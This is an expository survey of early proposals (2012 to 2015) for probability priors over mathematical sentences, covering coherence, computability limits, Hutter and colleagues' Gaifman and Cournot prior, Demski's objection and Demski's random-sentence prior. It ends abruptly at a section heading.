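# Early proposals for computable priors over mathematical sentences, 2012 to 2015

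## What a prior over mathematical sentences is, and what computability allows

A prior over mathematical sentences is a function that gives each sentence of a formal language a probability before the reasoner sees any evidence. It lets a reasoner hold graded beliefs about claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Between 2012 and 2015, a small group of researchers, including Marcus Hutter, Abram Demski, Will Sawin, Benya Fallenstein and Paul Christiano, tried to construct such functions and find programs that approximate them. Their constructions differ considerably, but all of them must work around the same theorem about what a program can compute.

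*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is fixed and a long enough calculation would produce it. They are uncertain only because they lack computing time. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, announced a 2015 paper on the subject by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein in *New report*. In the paper's abstract, the typical case is a reasoner who knows a program and its programming language but not the program's output.

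Ordinary probability theory does not allow this doubt. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) lists axioms for probabilities on sentences. One gives every logical truth probability 1, and another makes a sentence at least as probable as any sentence that implies it. So anyone who is certain of the rules of arithmetic and of a definition of π must also be certain of the digit, however long the calculation. Philosophers call the required state logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950, according to *Logical Induction* (2016), a later paper on the same subject.

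### Sentences, proofs and complete theories

A formal language has a fixed set of symbols and a grammar precise enough for a program to tell which strings are sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a program can check proofs as well. A theorem is a sentence with a proof, and a sentence is refutable if its negation has a proof. Axioms are consistent if no sentence is both a theorem and refutable.

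Most of the work on priors uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying the natural numbers, with a rule for mathematical induction. PA can express facts about computer programs, because the steps of a program can be encoded as numbers. Whenever a program halts with some output, the record of its run can be expanded into a proof in PA that it does so. Of the ten sentences that each give a different value for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, PA therefore proves the true one and refutes the other nine, though nobody will ever write out the calculation step by step.

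Other sentences are independent, meaning that PA neither proves nor refutes them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such sentences exist if PA is consistent. The usual example is the arithmetical sentence that expresses PA's consistency. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that, for each sentence, contains either it or its negation. PA has many complete extensions, which all contain PA's theorems but differ in which independent sentences they contain.

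### Coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define a function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 as coherent with respect to a theory T if it meets these conditions:

1. If φ is a theorem of T, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The other familiar laws follow. Since φ and not-φ exclude each other and "φ or not-φ" is a theorem, P(φ) + P(not-φ) = 1, so a refutable sentence gets 0. If T proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, then φ and not-ψ exclude each other and "φ or not-ψ" is a theorem, so P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ) = 1. Equivalent sentences therefore have the same probability.

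Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that a coherent function is the same thing as a probability distribution over the complete theories that extend T. P(φ) is the probability that a theory drawn from this distribution contains φ.

A language with two sentences is enough to see how this works. Let A be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Let B be a weaker claim, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers which each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repetitions. A prime has exactly one prime factor, so A implies B. Suppose that this implication is the only axiom. Three combinations of truth values are then consistent, and any weights that add up to 1 will do:

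| A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.6 |
| false | true | 0.2 |
| false | false | 0.2 |

Adding the weights of the rows where each sentence is true gives P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.8. A coherent P also determines the weights, because they are the probabilities of "A and B", "not-A and B" and "not-A and not-B".

The same table shows a limitation of coherence. In September 2026 the language model GPT-6 Astra proved B, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), while A remains open. A reasoner with the weights above who hears of the proof drops the last row and divides the other weights by 0.8, which raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.75. This update seems sensible, but it is impossible for a function that is coherent with respect to axioms strong enough for the proof. B always followed from those axioms, so the last row had weight 0 from the start.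 As Yuan points out, coherent probabilities can change when the reasoner adopts a new axiom, but not because the reasoner has thought longer about the old ones.

Because a real language has infinitely many sentences, the table becomes an infinite tree that forks once for each sentence, in some fixed order. A complete theory contains each sentence or its negation, so it corresponds to an infinite path through the tree. Each fork gets the probability of the conjunction of the choices that lead to it. Coherence then makes the probability of a fork equal to the sum of the probabilities of the two forks after it, which fixes a probability distribution over whole paths. The inconsistent paths have a total probability of 0, because a contradiction uses only finitely many sentences, so the probability along such a path drops to 0 after finitely many steps.

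### Why no program computes a coherent function

Probabilities can be irrational, so a program can at best approximate them to any desired accuracy. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) therefore call P computable if a program can take any sentence φ and any number n and output an approximation within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ).

Suppose a program does this for some P that is coherent with respect to PA. With n = 2, every output is off by at most 1/4. A theorem has probability 1, so its output is at least 3/4. A refutable sentence has probability 0, so its output is at most 1/4. Independent sentences may have outputs above or below 1/2, but checking whether each output is above 1/2 separates all the theorems from all the refutable sentences.

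No program can do that. The two sets are recursively inseparable (or "computably inseparable"), and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites work by Raymond Smullyan from 1958 for this result. To prove it, suppose a program S halts on every sentence, accepts every theorem and rejects every refutable sentence. A technique that goes back to Gödel gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "S rejects G". Now run S on G.

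- If S rejects G, the record of the run gives a proof in PA that S rejects G. That is also a proof of G, so S should have accepted it.
- If S accepts G, the record gives a proof in PA that S does not reject G. That refutes G, so S should have rejected it.

S is wrong in either case, so no such S exists, and no computable P is coherent with respect to PA.

Weakening the axioms does not help much. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) notes that Smullyan's work gives the same result for R, a very weak theory of arithmetic. Imamura mentions an exception, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for which an algorithm can decide every sentence. But that language cannot describe computer programs in general, and programs were much of the reason for wanting a prior.

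Mercier and colleagues also rule out a weaker option, a program that only produces ever better lower bounds on each probability. Subtracting a lower bound on P(not-φ) from 1 gives an upper bound on P(φ). Lower bounds for every sentence would therefore let us approximate every probability as closely as desired from both sides, and P would be computable after all.

### Approximation in the limit, or less than full coherence

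One solution is to let the program keep revising its answers. Garrabrant and colleagues call P approximable if some program outputs a fraction M_n(φ) for every sentence φ and every stage n, and M_n(φ) converges to P(φ) as n grows. The program need not indicate how close M_n(φ) is to P(φ).

Coherent functions of this kind exist. Mercier and colleagues use a construction from Solomon Feferman's 1960 work. It goes through a list of all sentences and keeps each one unless the axioms and the sentences already kept refute it, in which case it keeps the negation. The result is a complete theory. No program can carry out this procedure directly, because a search for a refutation may never end. Instead, at stage n, a program can search the proofs of length up to n and keep the sentence for now if it finds no refutation. A longer search may later reverse that decision, and with it the decisions on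 sentences further down the list. But each sentence has only finitely many others before it, so its status changes only finitely many times.

The function that assigns 1 to the sentences in this theory and 0 to the rest is coherent and approximable, but it is a bad prior because no evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several complete theories from different starting assumptions and take a weighted average, which gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

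They are not satisfied with the outcome, because it holds only in the limit and comes with no guarantee about how fast the probabilities converge. For finite reasoners, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast an estimate converges. Garrabrant and colleagues raise the related objection that a program could give the digit of π any probabilities until it had calculated the digit, then switch to 1 and 0, and still converge to a coherent function. I think this is the more damaging objection, because people need the probabilities before the calculation, not after it.

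The alternative is to give up full coherence and keep computability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states that a distribution over the sentences of a rich theory is either uncomputable or inconsistent with that theory. A "computable" prior in the literature can therefore mean either a coherent function that a program approximates in the limit, or a function that a program actually computes but that only partly obeys the laws of probability.

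### Π1, Σ2 and Π2 sentences

How much a program can find out about a sentence depends on the sentence's form, which logicians classify by the "for all" and "there is" phrases at the front.

A Π1 sentence has the form "for all x", followed by a condition that a program can check for each x. Goldbach's conjecture is an example, since a program can check any given even number by trying the primes below it. If a Π1 sentence is false, it has a counterexample that PA can verify, so every coherent P gives it probability 0. If it is true, PA may or may not prove it. A coherent P can therefore assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1 only to Π1 sentences that are true but unprovable in PA.

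A Π2 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y", again followed by a checkable condition. An example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that for every number x there is a larger number y such that y and y + 2 are both prime. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) discussed it as a conjecture in September 2026. The negation of the twin prime conjecture is a Σ2 sentence, with "there is" before "for all", and states that there is a number x beyond which no twin primes occur. We can't confirm the conjecture by finding a single pair of twin primes or refute it by finding a finite stretch without any.

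A program can converge to the truth about every Π1 sentence by assuming each one true until it finds a counterexample, but no program converges to the truth about every Π2 sentence.

### Where the idea came from

Garrabrant and colleagues date the study of probabilities on logical sentences to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Gaifman in 1964, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) credits Gaifman with developing the notion of coherence. In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir studied languages that combine arithmetic with predicates for empirical facts. They gave probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, provable or not, and allowed uncertainty only about the empirical part.

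That choice makes computation even harder. Alfred Tarski had shown that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues explain that, as a result, no formula defines a probability function of the Gaifman–Snir kind on the whole language. A formula does define any function that a program can approximate in the limit, so no program can approximate a Gaifman–Snir function, even if it may revise its answers forever. Requiring certainty only about theorems, not about all truths, makes it possible for such a program to approximate a prior.

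In a 2004 article on reasoning with limited resources, Gaifman himself took a different approach. He proposed that a reasoner consider a finite set of sentences, and that its probabilities respect only deductions whose steps all lie in that set. Suppose the set contains the ten possible claims about the distant digit of π and the statement that exactly one of them is true, but none of the intermediate steps of the calculation. The reasoner can then assign each claim a probability of 1/10 while respecting the permitted deductions. If it adds enough of the calculation to the set, the probabilities have to change. The proposal therefore allows for logical uncertainty, but the probabilities depend on which sentences are in the set. It also leaves open which probabilities to choose among the many that respect the permitted deductions.

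### What the proposers wanted

Coherence has the same limitation. It allows any weights on the complete theories, including unreasonable ones, so the researchers of 2012 to 2015 looked for further conditions. They wanted the prior to be approximable, for the reasons above, and also non-dogmatic, which means that it gives positive probability to every sentence that the axioms do not refute. Under Bayes' rule, a sentence that starts at probability 0 stays there whatever the evidence, so a dogmatic prior can permanently rule out a possible axiom.

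Another aim was for the prior to learn from examples. Someone who has checked a general claim for a million numbers without finding an exception should be more confident that it holds for the next number, and perhaps for all numbers. The Gaifman condition is a strict version of this requirement. It sets the probability of a "for all x" sentence equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n instances all hold.

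Finally, a prior should make sensible use of frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of computations that output 1 on a tenth of their inputs, where no fast method predicts the results better than a constant guess of 1/10. They suggest that a good reasoner should eventually assign a probability of 1/10 to the next output being 1, and keep that estimate until it has time to run the computation.

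## Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther: a prior that learns universal laws

The first construction from this period fully achieves one of these aims, learning from examples, and gives up computability to do so. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, start with a reasoner who has probabilities for some sentences and ask what probabilities the other sentences should get. They had presented an early version at a New York workshop in 2011, and the journal version, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilities on sentences in an expressive logic*, followed two years later. They have six wishes for the probabilities:

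1. They agree with what the reasoner already knows.
2. They come with a consistent procedure for drawing inferences.
3. They reduce to ordinary deduction when the known probabilities are all 0 or 1.
4. They allow inductive reasoning by Bayes' rule.
5. They allow learning in the limit, as evidence accumulates.
6. They allow instances to confirm a universal hypothesis, meaning a sentence of the form "for all x".

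Coherence and Bayes' rule largely satisfy the first four. The sixth is the hardest. In a shorter conference paper, *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2013) write that the inability to confirm universal hypotheses has plagued "most if not all systems so far".

In a standard example from the philosophy of science, the ravens are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a prior treats the colour of each as an independent fair coin flip between black and not black. This prior is coherent, but it gives "all ravens are black" probability 0, because the first m ravens are all black with probability 2⁻ᵐ and the law can't be more probable than that for any m. However many black ravens the reasoner observes, the law still has probability 0 and the next raven is still black with probability 1/2. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior has to deal with quantified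 sentences directly, even if the reasoner only wants to predict the next raven.

### The language

In PA, "for all" ranges over numbers. In higher-order logic, it can also range over properties and functions. Induction then needs only one axiom: any property that holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, holds of every number. PA needs infinitely many axioms for this, one for each formula that expresses a property.

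Hutter and colleagues chose higher-order logic because it is close to how people write mathematics informally, and because its theories can contain probability densities as ordinary functions. A reasoner can then express uncertainty inside a sentence ("this coin lands heads with probability 1/2") as well as assign a probability to the sentence itself.

An interpretation of such a language fixes what its symbols stand for, and so makes each sentence true or false. A model of a sentence is an interpretation in which the sentence is true. Hutter and colleagues follow the logician Leon Henkin in letting "for all functions" range over some suitable collection of functions, which need not contain every function. This makes the logic compact, meaning that a set of sentences has a model if every finite subset of it has one.

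Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther define coherence with respect to logic alone. Only sentences that are true in every interpretation have to get probability 1, so the axioms of arithmetic start out as a hypothesis whose probability can change with evidence.

### The Gaifman condition and separating interpretations

Let t₁, t₂, t₃, … list all the names that the language can form for objects of the relevant kind. For numbers, the list 0, 1, 2, … is enough. The Gaifman condition is then

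P(for all x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(t₁) and φ(t₂) and … and φ(tₙ)) as n → ∞.

Coherence guarantees only that the probability of the universal sentence is at most the limit, because the sentence implies each conjunction on the right. The probability may be smaller because the universal sentence can fail for an object without a name even when every conjunction holds.

Hutter and colleagues give an example with the symbols 0, S for "the next number" and a predicate B. They interpret these over the natural numbers plus a second chain of objects, ordered like the integers, that can't be reached by counting up from 0. B holds of everything except one object in the second chain, so B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on are all true but "for all x, B(x)" is false. A prior that puts all its weight on this interpretation gives each of these instances probability 1 and the law probability 0. Adding axioms to exclude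 such cases doesn't work in general, because if every finite set of instances is consistent with the existence of an exception, then by compactness the full set is too.

Hutter and colleagues solve this by restricting the interpretations to separating ones. An interpretation is separating if, whenever two expressions of the language stand for different functions, the language has a name for some argument at which the functions differ. This covers universal sentences because a property is a function from objects to truth values. If B fails for some object, it differs from the property that holds of everything, so the two differ at a named object. A false universal sentence therefore always has a named counterexample. The interpretation with the second chain is not separating.

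For a language with countably many symbols, they prove that a coherent P satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when the non-separating interpretations have total probability 0. Mercier and colleagues prove that if all the interpretations share one fixed domain in which every object has a name, the Gaifman condition holds without a separate assumption. In both cases, the condition amounts to certainty that there are no unnamed exceptions.

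What counts as a name therefore matters. Many versions of higher-order logic contain a description operator, which turns a property into the name of the one object that has it. In the example above, "the object that is not B" would name the exception in the second chain. The list of names would then have to include this description, and a reasoner who checked 0, 1, 2, … would never cover all the instances. Hutter and colleagues leave the operator out of their logic and write that they know of no other way around the problem.

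### Two versions of the Cournot condition

The Gaifman condition doesn't help with a law whose probability is 0 from the start, as in the raven example. For this, Hutter and colleagues turn to Antoine Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century mathematician. According to Cournot's principle, an event of probability zero, or close to it, that someone singles out in advance will not happen. Conversely, anything that can happen should have a probability above zero. They consider two ways of making this precise:

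- **Strong Cournot condition:** P(φ) > 0 for every sentence φ that has a model.
- **Cournot condition:** P(φ) > 0 for every sentence φ that has a separating model.

The strong condition conflicts with the Gaifman condition, even though it seems the natural choice. Hutter and colleagues construct a prior that puts half its weight on a non-separating interpretation and divides the other half among models of all the satisfiable sentences. This prior meets the strong condition but violates Gaifman's. The example covers only one prior, but another of theirs can be used to show that in some languages every prior meeting the strong condition violates Gaifman's.

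Suppose a language has only one name, a, and one predicate, p. The sentence "p holds of a, but not of everything" has models, so the strong condition requires it to have positive probability. But since a is the only name, the Gaifman condition makes the probability of "p holds of everything" equal to the probability of p(a). The sentence's probability is the difference between these two, so it is 0. The plain condition does not require a positive probability here, because in every model of the sentence the object that p does not hold of has no name, so none of the models is separating.

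The same thing happens in arithmetic. Let A be the conjunction of the Peano axioms in higher-order form, and let C be the sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction from A". If A is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem "A and C" is also consistent, so the strong condition gives it a positive probability. But for each number, A proves that the number encodes no such proof, so the Gaifman condition gives "A and C" probability 0. A prior that can learn universal laws from their instances therefore can't give every consistent sentence a positive probability.

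### The construction

For any countable language, Hutter and colleagues construct a prior that satisfies the Gaifman and the plain Cournot conditions:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model: χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, …
2. For each i, choose one separating interpretation Iᵢ in which χᵢ is true.
3. Give Iᵢ the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), that is, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. If the same interpretation comes up more than once, add its weights.
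4. Let P(φ) be the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which φ is true.

The weights sum to 1 because 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so the series telescopes. P is coherent because it is a weighted average of interpretations, each of which obeys the laws of logic. It satisfies the Cournot condition because χᵢ is true in Iᵢ and therefore has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)).

The Gaifman condition requires the probability that the first n instances of a law hold to converge to the probability of the law itself as n grows. The two probabilities differ by the total weight of the interpretations in which the law is false but its first counterexample comes after tₙ. Every chosen interpretation is separating, so if the law is false in one, some term on the list names a counterexample, and the interpretation no longer counts toward the difference once n reaches that term. The difference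 therefore shrinks to 0.

The proof is short and leaves the order of the list and the choice of interpretations arbitrary, though both affect the probabilities. Hutter and colleagues also prove that every Cournot prior is a weighted average of coherent functions, one of which is certain of χ₁, another of χ₂, and so on, so there are a great many such priors to choose from. When they apply their theory to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, they have to require separately that the prior treat the three doors alike, because neither condition ensures this.

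### How the prior learns

Suppose that the first n instances of a law hold. The law implies all of them, so Bayes' rule gives

P(law | first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances).

The Gaifman condition makes the denominator fall towards P(law) as n grows, and the Cournot condition makes P(law) positive if the law has a separating model, so the ratio tends to 1. The converse also holds, because the ratio stays below 1 if the denominator levels off above P(law), and is 0 if P(law) is 0. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if it satisfies both conditions.

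Suppose a law has prior probability 0.01 and its instances are otherwise independent fair coin flips. After 10 confirming instances, the law's probability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/1024), or about 0.91. A second prior, which violates the Gaifman condition, also assigns the law 0.01, but it assigns 0.005 to the possibility that every named instance holds and an unnamed exception exists, and the remaining 0.985 to coin flips.

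| Confirming instances | P(law), Gaifman condition holds | P(law), unnamed exception possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.218 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.626 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.667 |
| limit | 1 | 0.667 |

The second prior gets stuck at 0.01/0.015, or two thirds, because no observation of a named object can count against an unnamed exception.

The coin flips make the first prior learn quickly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because a prior can meet both conditions and still learn slowly. For example, a rival hypothesis might be that B holds for every number below a trillion and fails at a trillion. It also has a separating model, so it gets a positive probability too. If that probability is 100 times the probability of "for all x, B(x)", the law's probability stays below 1 percent until the trillionth number has been checked.

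Hutter and colleagues extend to higher-order logic the work of Gaifman and Snir in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982). Gaifman and Snir prove that, as a reasoner gathers evidence that can distinguish any two possible worlds, the probability of each hypothesis converges to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. They also prove that two reasoners who give probability 0 to the same things will come to agree. But without further assumptions, nobody can estimate how long convergence or agreement will take. Both results hold only "with probability 1" according to the prior itself, so Gaifman and Snir describe them as an inner justification, which doesn't show that one should have started with that prior.

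### Extending beliefs about a few sentences

A reasoner may also have uncertain opinions, such as a probability of 0.3 for one sentence and 0.8 for another. To handle these, Hutter and colleagues list the 2ⁿ combinations of truth values for the n sentences, as in the table for Goldbach's conjecture above. The opinions can be part of a coherent P if and only if one can give the combinations non-negative weights that add up to 1, reproduce the opinions, and are 0 for every inconsistent combination.

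Usually many sets of weights qualify. The second step is to choose the one that departs least from a prior ξ, for which they recommend one that satisfies both conditions. They measure the departure by relative entropy,

Σ P(ψ) log (P(ψ)/ξ(ψ)),

where ψ runs over the combinations. The solution rescales ξ by a constant factor within each combination and changes nothing else. Suppose that an expert persuades the reasoner to raise the law in the example above from 0.01 to 0.5. The new function is then half "ξ given the law" and half "ξ given that the law fails", so the first instance holds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the reasoner becomes certain of a sentence, the method reduces to Bayes' rule. The result always satisfies the Gaifman condition if ξ does.

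### Demski's objection

In July 2013, Laurent (2013) recommended the conference paper in a mailing-list thread named after it, *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, and guessed that Abram Demski would like it. Demski had just returned from a MIRI workshop where the participants had discussed something similar, and he replied that they had decided the Gaifman condition was "probably a bad idea". Their reason was an argument by induction on the number of quantifiers (the "for all" and "there is" phrases) in a sentence.

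Start with a coherent prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition, and give it all the basic facts of arithmetic, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 × 6 ≠ 25. (A prior that is coherent with respect to PA has these already, because PA proves them.)

1. **One quantifier.** If "there is an x such that φ(x)" is true, some number is an example. The basic facts establish the example, so the sentence gets probability 1. If "for all x, φ(x)" is true, the basic facts establish every instance, and the Gaifman condition gives the universal sentence probability 1. False sentences get 0, because their negations are true.
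2. **Two quantifiers.** The prior now has the right value for every sentence with one quantifier, so these can play the part of the basic facts. Take the twin prime conjecture. Each of its instances has the form "there is a pair of twin primes above x". If the conjecture is true, all of these are true and have probability 1 by the first step, and the Gaifman condition then gives the conjecture itself probability 1. If it is false, some instance is false and has probability 0, which pulls the conjecture down to 0.
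3. **More quantifiers.** The same reasoning takes us from each level to the next.

So the prior gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. As with Gaifman and Snir's functions, Tarski's theorem implies that no formula of arithmetic defines the prior and no program can approximate it, even with unlimited revisions. Approximation already fails for Π2 sentences, which have two quantifiers, because the program's guesses would have to settle above 1/2 for the true ones and below 1/2 for the false ones, and no program can converge to the truth about every Π2 sentence.

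The argument applies to the prior of Hutter and colleagues even though they don't assume the axioms of arithmetic. The conjunction A of the Peano axioms has a separating model, so it gets a positive probability, and P(φ | A) = P(φ and A)/P(A). This ratio is 1 for true sentences of arithmetic and 0 for false ones. A program that approximated P would also approximate the ratio, and could therefore decide which sentences of arithmetic are true, which no program can do.

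No program can carry out the first step of the construction, which is to list the sentences that have a separating model. For a sentence θ of arithmetic, "A and θ" has a separating model exactly when θ is true, so the list identifies every true sentence of arithmetic. Hutter and colleagues knew that no program can decide which sentences belong on the list. They hoped that an "asymptotic or approximate or incomplete calculus" for this might still be useful, and they left how to approximate their prior as an open problem. Demski's argument rules out an asymptotic calculus, one that eventually gets every sentence right, but an incomplete one remains possible.

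### Hutter's reply

Hutter answered a few hours later in the thread that Laurent had started, and did not dispute the mathematics. The reply makes two points.

First, Hutter regards the prior as a model of induction, not of uncertainty about true but unprovable statements. Given the Peano axioms, it assigns probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the natural numbers, including the one Gödel used to show that the axioms are incomplete. Someone who is unsure whether 1 + 1 = 2 should instead treat the axioms as universal hypotheses and individual results of arithmetic as data. The probability of the axioms will then converge to 1, just as the probability that all ravens are black does.

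The prior was never meant to be computable. Hutter calls it a "theoretical gold standard to approximate and aim at" and compares it with Ray Solomonoff's prior, which predicts a sequence of observations by weighing all the programs that could have produced it, with more weight for shorter programs. No program computes Solomonoff's prior either, but Hutter admits that a program can at least approximate it in the limit, while no formula of arithmetic can even define the Gaifman and Cournot prior. That makes the Gaifman and Cournot prior "much 'worse'" for computability, but it is also more powerful for induction. In practice one has to approximate both priors, and which of their properties are kept depends on the approximation. But an approximation has to keep the Gaifman condition at least for "hypotheses of practical interest", and Hutter knew of no other method that gets this right.

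### What each side establishes

Demski concluded that the condition seems useless for probabilities that are supposed to "capture uncertainty about mathematics". The argument is decisive for that purpose, and Hutter in effect accepts it in his first point. A reasoner who has this prior and accepts the Peano axioms gives every sentence of arithmetic probability 1 or 0, including the twin prime conjecture. We can't find out which probability the conjecture gets from the construction, because we would have to know the answer before we could build the prior.

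The argument doesn't show that the condition is useless for learning about ravens, because a reasoner can be certain about all of arithmetic and still have a lot to learn about which birds are black. Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther were asking about this second kind of learning in their 2012 paper, and the argument doesn't affect their theorem.

The comparison with Solomonoff is harder to defend. If a sequence of computed guesses converges to a standard, one can approach that standard by computing for longer. No such sequence exists for the Gaifman and Cournot prior on the whole language, so any approximation must omit some sentences or get some of them wrong, however long it runs.

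How much one can save by leaving things out is a question on which Gaifman and Snir had made progress three decades earlier. In their setting the prior knows every truth of arithmetic from the start, and they ask how hard it is to compute the probabilities of plain statements about individual cases, such as "raven 7 is black and raven 9 is not". Some of their results favour Hutter:

- For any list of patterns that a program can generate, some computable prior gives every pattern on the list a positive probability, and so learns whichever one is true.
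- If the language describes the world with predicates only, and not with functions, some prior gives a positive probability to every consistent Π1 law about the world, and a program can approximate its probabilities for individual cases in the limit.

Others show that every computable prior fails to learn some computable pattern. Given such a prior, one can define a pattern case by case, always choosing the outcome that the prior makes less likely, up to a rounding error. This pattern is computable, but however many cases have fitted it so far, the prior's probability that the next one fits stays below 1/2 plus a margin that one can make as small as one likes.

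Moving up the hierarchy of definable priors removes some of these gaps but never all of them. Gaifman and Snir consider the sentence "the predicate T holds of exactly those numbers that encode true sentences of arithmetic". It is consistent, but every prior that a formula of arithmetic can define gives it probability 0. If such a prior gave it positive probability, a sentence θ of arithmetic would be true exactly when the conjunction of this sentence with "T holds of the number that encodes θ" had positive probability. That would define truth in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Gaifman and Snir describe a general trade-off in which a prior becomes less dogmatic only by becoming more complex.

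There could well be a computable prior that learns all of Hutter's "hypotheses of practical interest", provided that someone can specify them in advance. The 2012 paper doesn't specify them, and its construction doesn't help with choosing them.

Hutter knew of no other method, and none can exist for confirming every universal hypothesis that has a separating model, because the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for that goal. Keeping a prior for arithmetic approximable therefore means confirming fewer laws. Demski had already tried this at the workshop by modifying an earlier prior that builds a theory from randomly drawn sentences. But Will Sawin had shown that even much weaker versions of the Gaifman condition have bad consequences. MIRI's December 2014 report gives his result that, under some plausible coherence requirements, a prior under which true Π1 sentences become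 certain has to give some true Π2 sentences arbitrarily low probabilities.

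## Demski: a theory built from randomly drawn sentences

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski introduced the prior that he tried to modify at the workshop. He proposed it as a replacement for Solomonoff's prior, which works well for predicting bits but badly for sentences. A program can approximate Demski's prior, but observing instances of a universal law never makes the law certain under it. Hutter's prior has the opposite properties.

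### Solomonoff's prior and the numbering of sentences

Solomonoff's prior is defined by running a program chosen by coin flips on a universal computer, which can run any program. The prior probability of a string of bits x is the probability that the output begins with x. Each program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ), so strings that short programs can print get most of the weight. If any computable process is producing the bits, the prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

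Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, write the prior as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output starts with x. Add up the expected squared errors of M's predictions over an infinite sequence, and the total is at most K(μ)(ln 2)/2, where μ is the true distribution and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for it. No program computes M, because nobody can tell in general whether a running program will go on to print x. But a program can approach M(x) from below by adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) each time it finds another suitable p.

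To apply M to mathematics, one could number the sentences and let bit n be 1 if sentence n is true and 0 if it is false. A reasoner would update M on the bits for the sentences it accepts and use the result to assign probabilities to the rest. Demski sees two problems with this.

M doesn't account for logical relations between the sentences. If sentence 12 is A and sentence 40 is not-A, M still gives some probability to bit 40 being 1 given that bit 12 is 1.

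The other concerns order. M mixes programs that print their bits one after another, but a search through proofs may reach sentence 40 long before sentence 12. No program can list the theorems of PA in numerical order, because any sentence the list skipped would not be a theorem, and the program would therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

Programs could instead print pairs of a location and a bit, in any order. But then a program might print (40, 1) and later (40, 0), and there are several ways to deal with the conflict:

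- **M′₁** uses the earliest bit for each location.
- **M′₂** throws out the whole program once it contradicts itself.
- **M′₃** uses the latest bit, and ignores a location if the program keeps changing its mind about it forever.

Each version can imitate the one before it. For example, an M′₂ program can reproduce M′₁ by checking its own output and suppressing any second bit for the same location. No program can approximate M′₃, even in the limit. None of the three makes the bits obey the laws of logic, so Demski draws sentences directly instead of bits.

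### The sampling process

In an earlier mailing-list message, *prior over assertions*, Demski (2009) asked what a preference for simple theories would look like if theories were sets of axioms instead of programs. *Current Probability Ideas* (2011), a post on Demski's blog, outlines the process. We imagine that someone made the universe by writing random sentences to settle each fact, never contradicting an earlier sentence.

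The 2012 paper uses first-order logic, in which "for all" ranges over objects but not over their properties. The language has an unlimited supply of predicate and function symbols. A random grammar, G, builds each sentence by choosing what to add at each point, such as "and", "not", "for all" or a predicate, with a fixed probability for each option. Symbols have numbers as subscripts, which G builds digit by digit. At each step, each of the ten digits has probability 1/11, as does stopping, so the subscript 7 has probability 1/121. Long sentences are rare because they require many choices.

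The process is then:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Draw a sentence from G.
3. If it contradicts the sentences already on the list, discard it. Otherwise add it to the list.
4. Go back to step 2, and never stop.

P_L(φ) is the probability that φ ever gets onto the list. We can also start the list with some axioms, such as those of PA.

Step 3 requires determining whether a contradiction exists, however long its proof, and no program can always do that. According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the exact process has to call a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever halt.

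Other descriptions of the prior differ in detail. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note mainly about the prior's trouble with known frequencies, weights each sentence by 2 to the power of minus its length and also skips sentences that already follow from the list. Skipping them doesn't change the probabilities, since they add nothing to the theory. The probabilities do depend on the weights, and the construction doesn't single out one choice.

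### Why the prior is coherent

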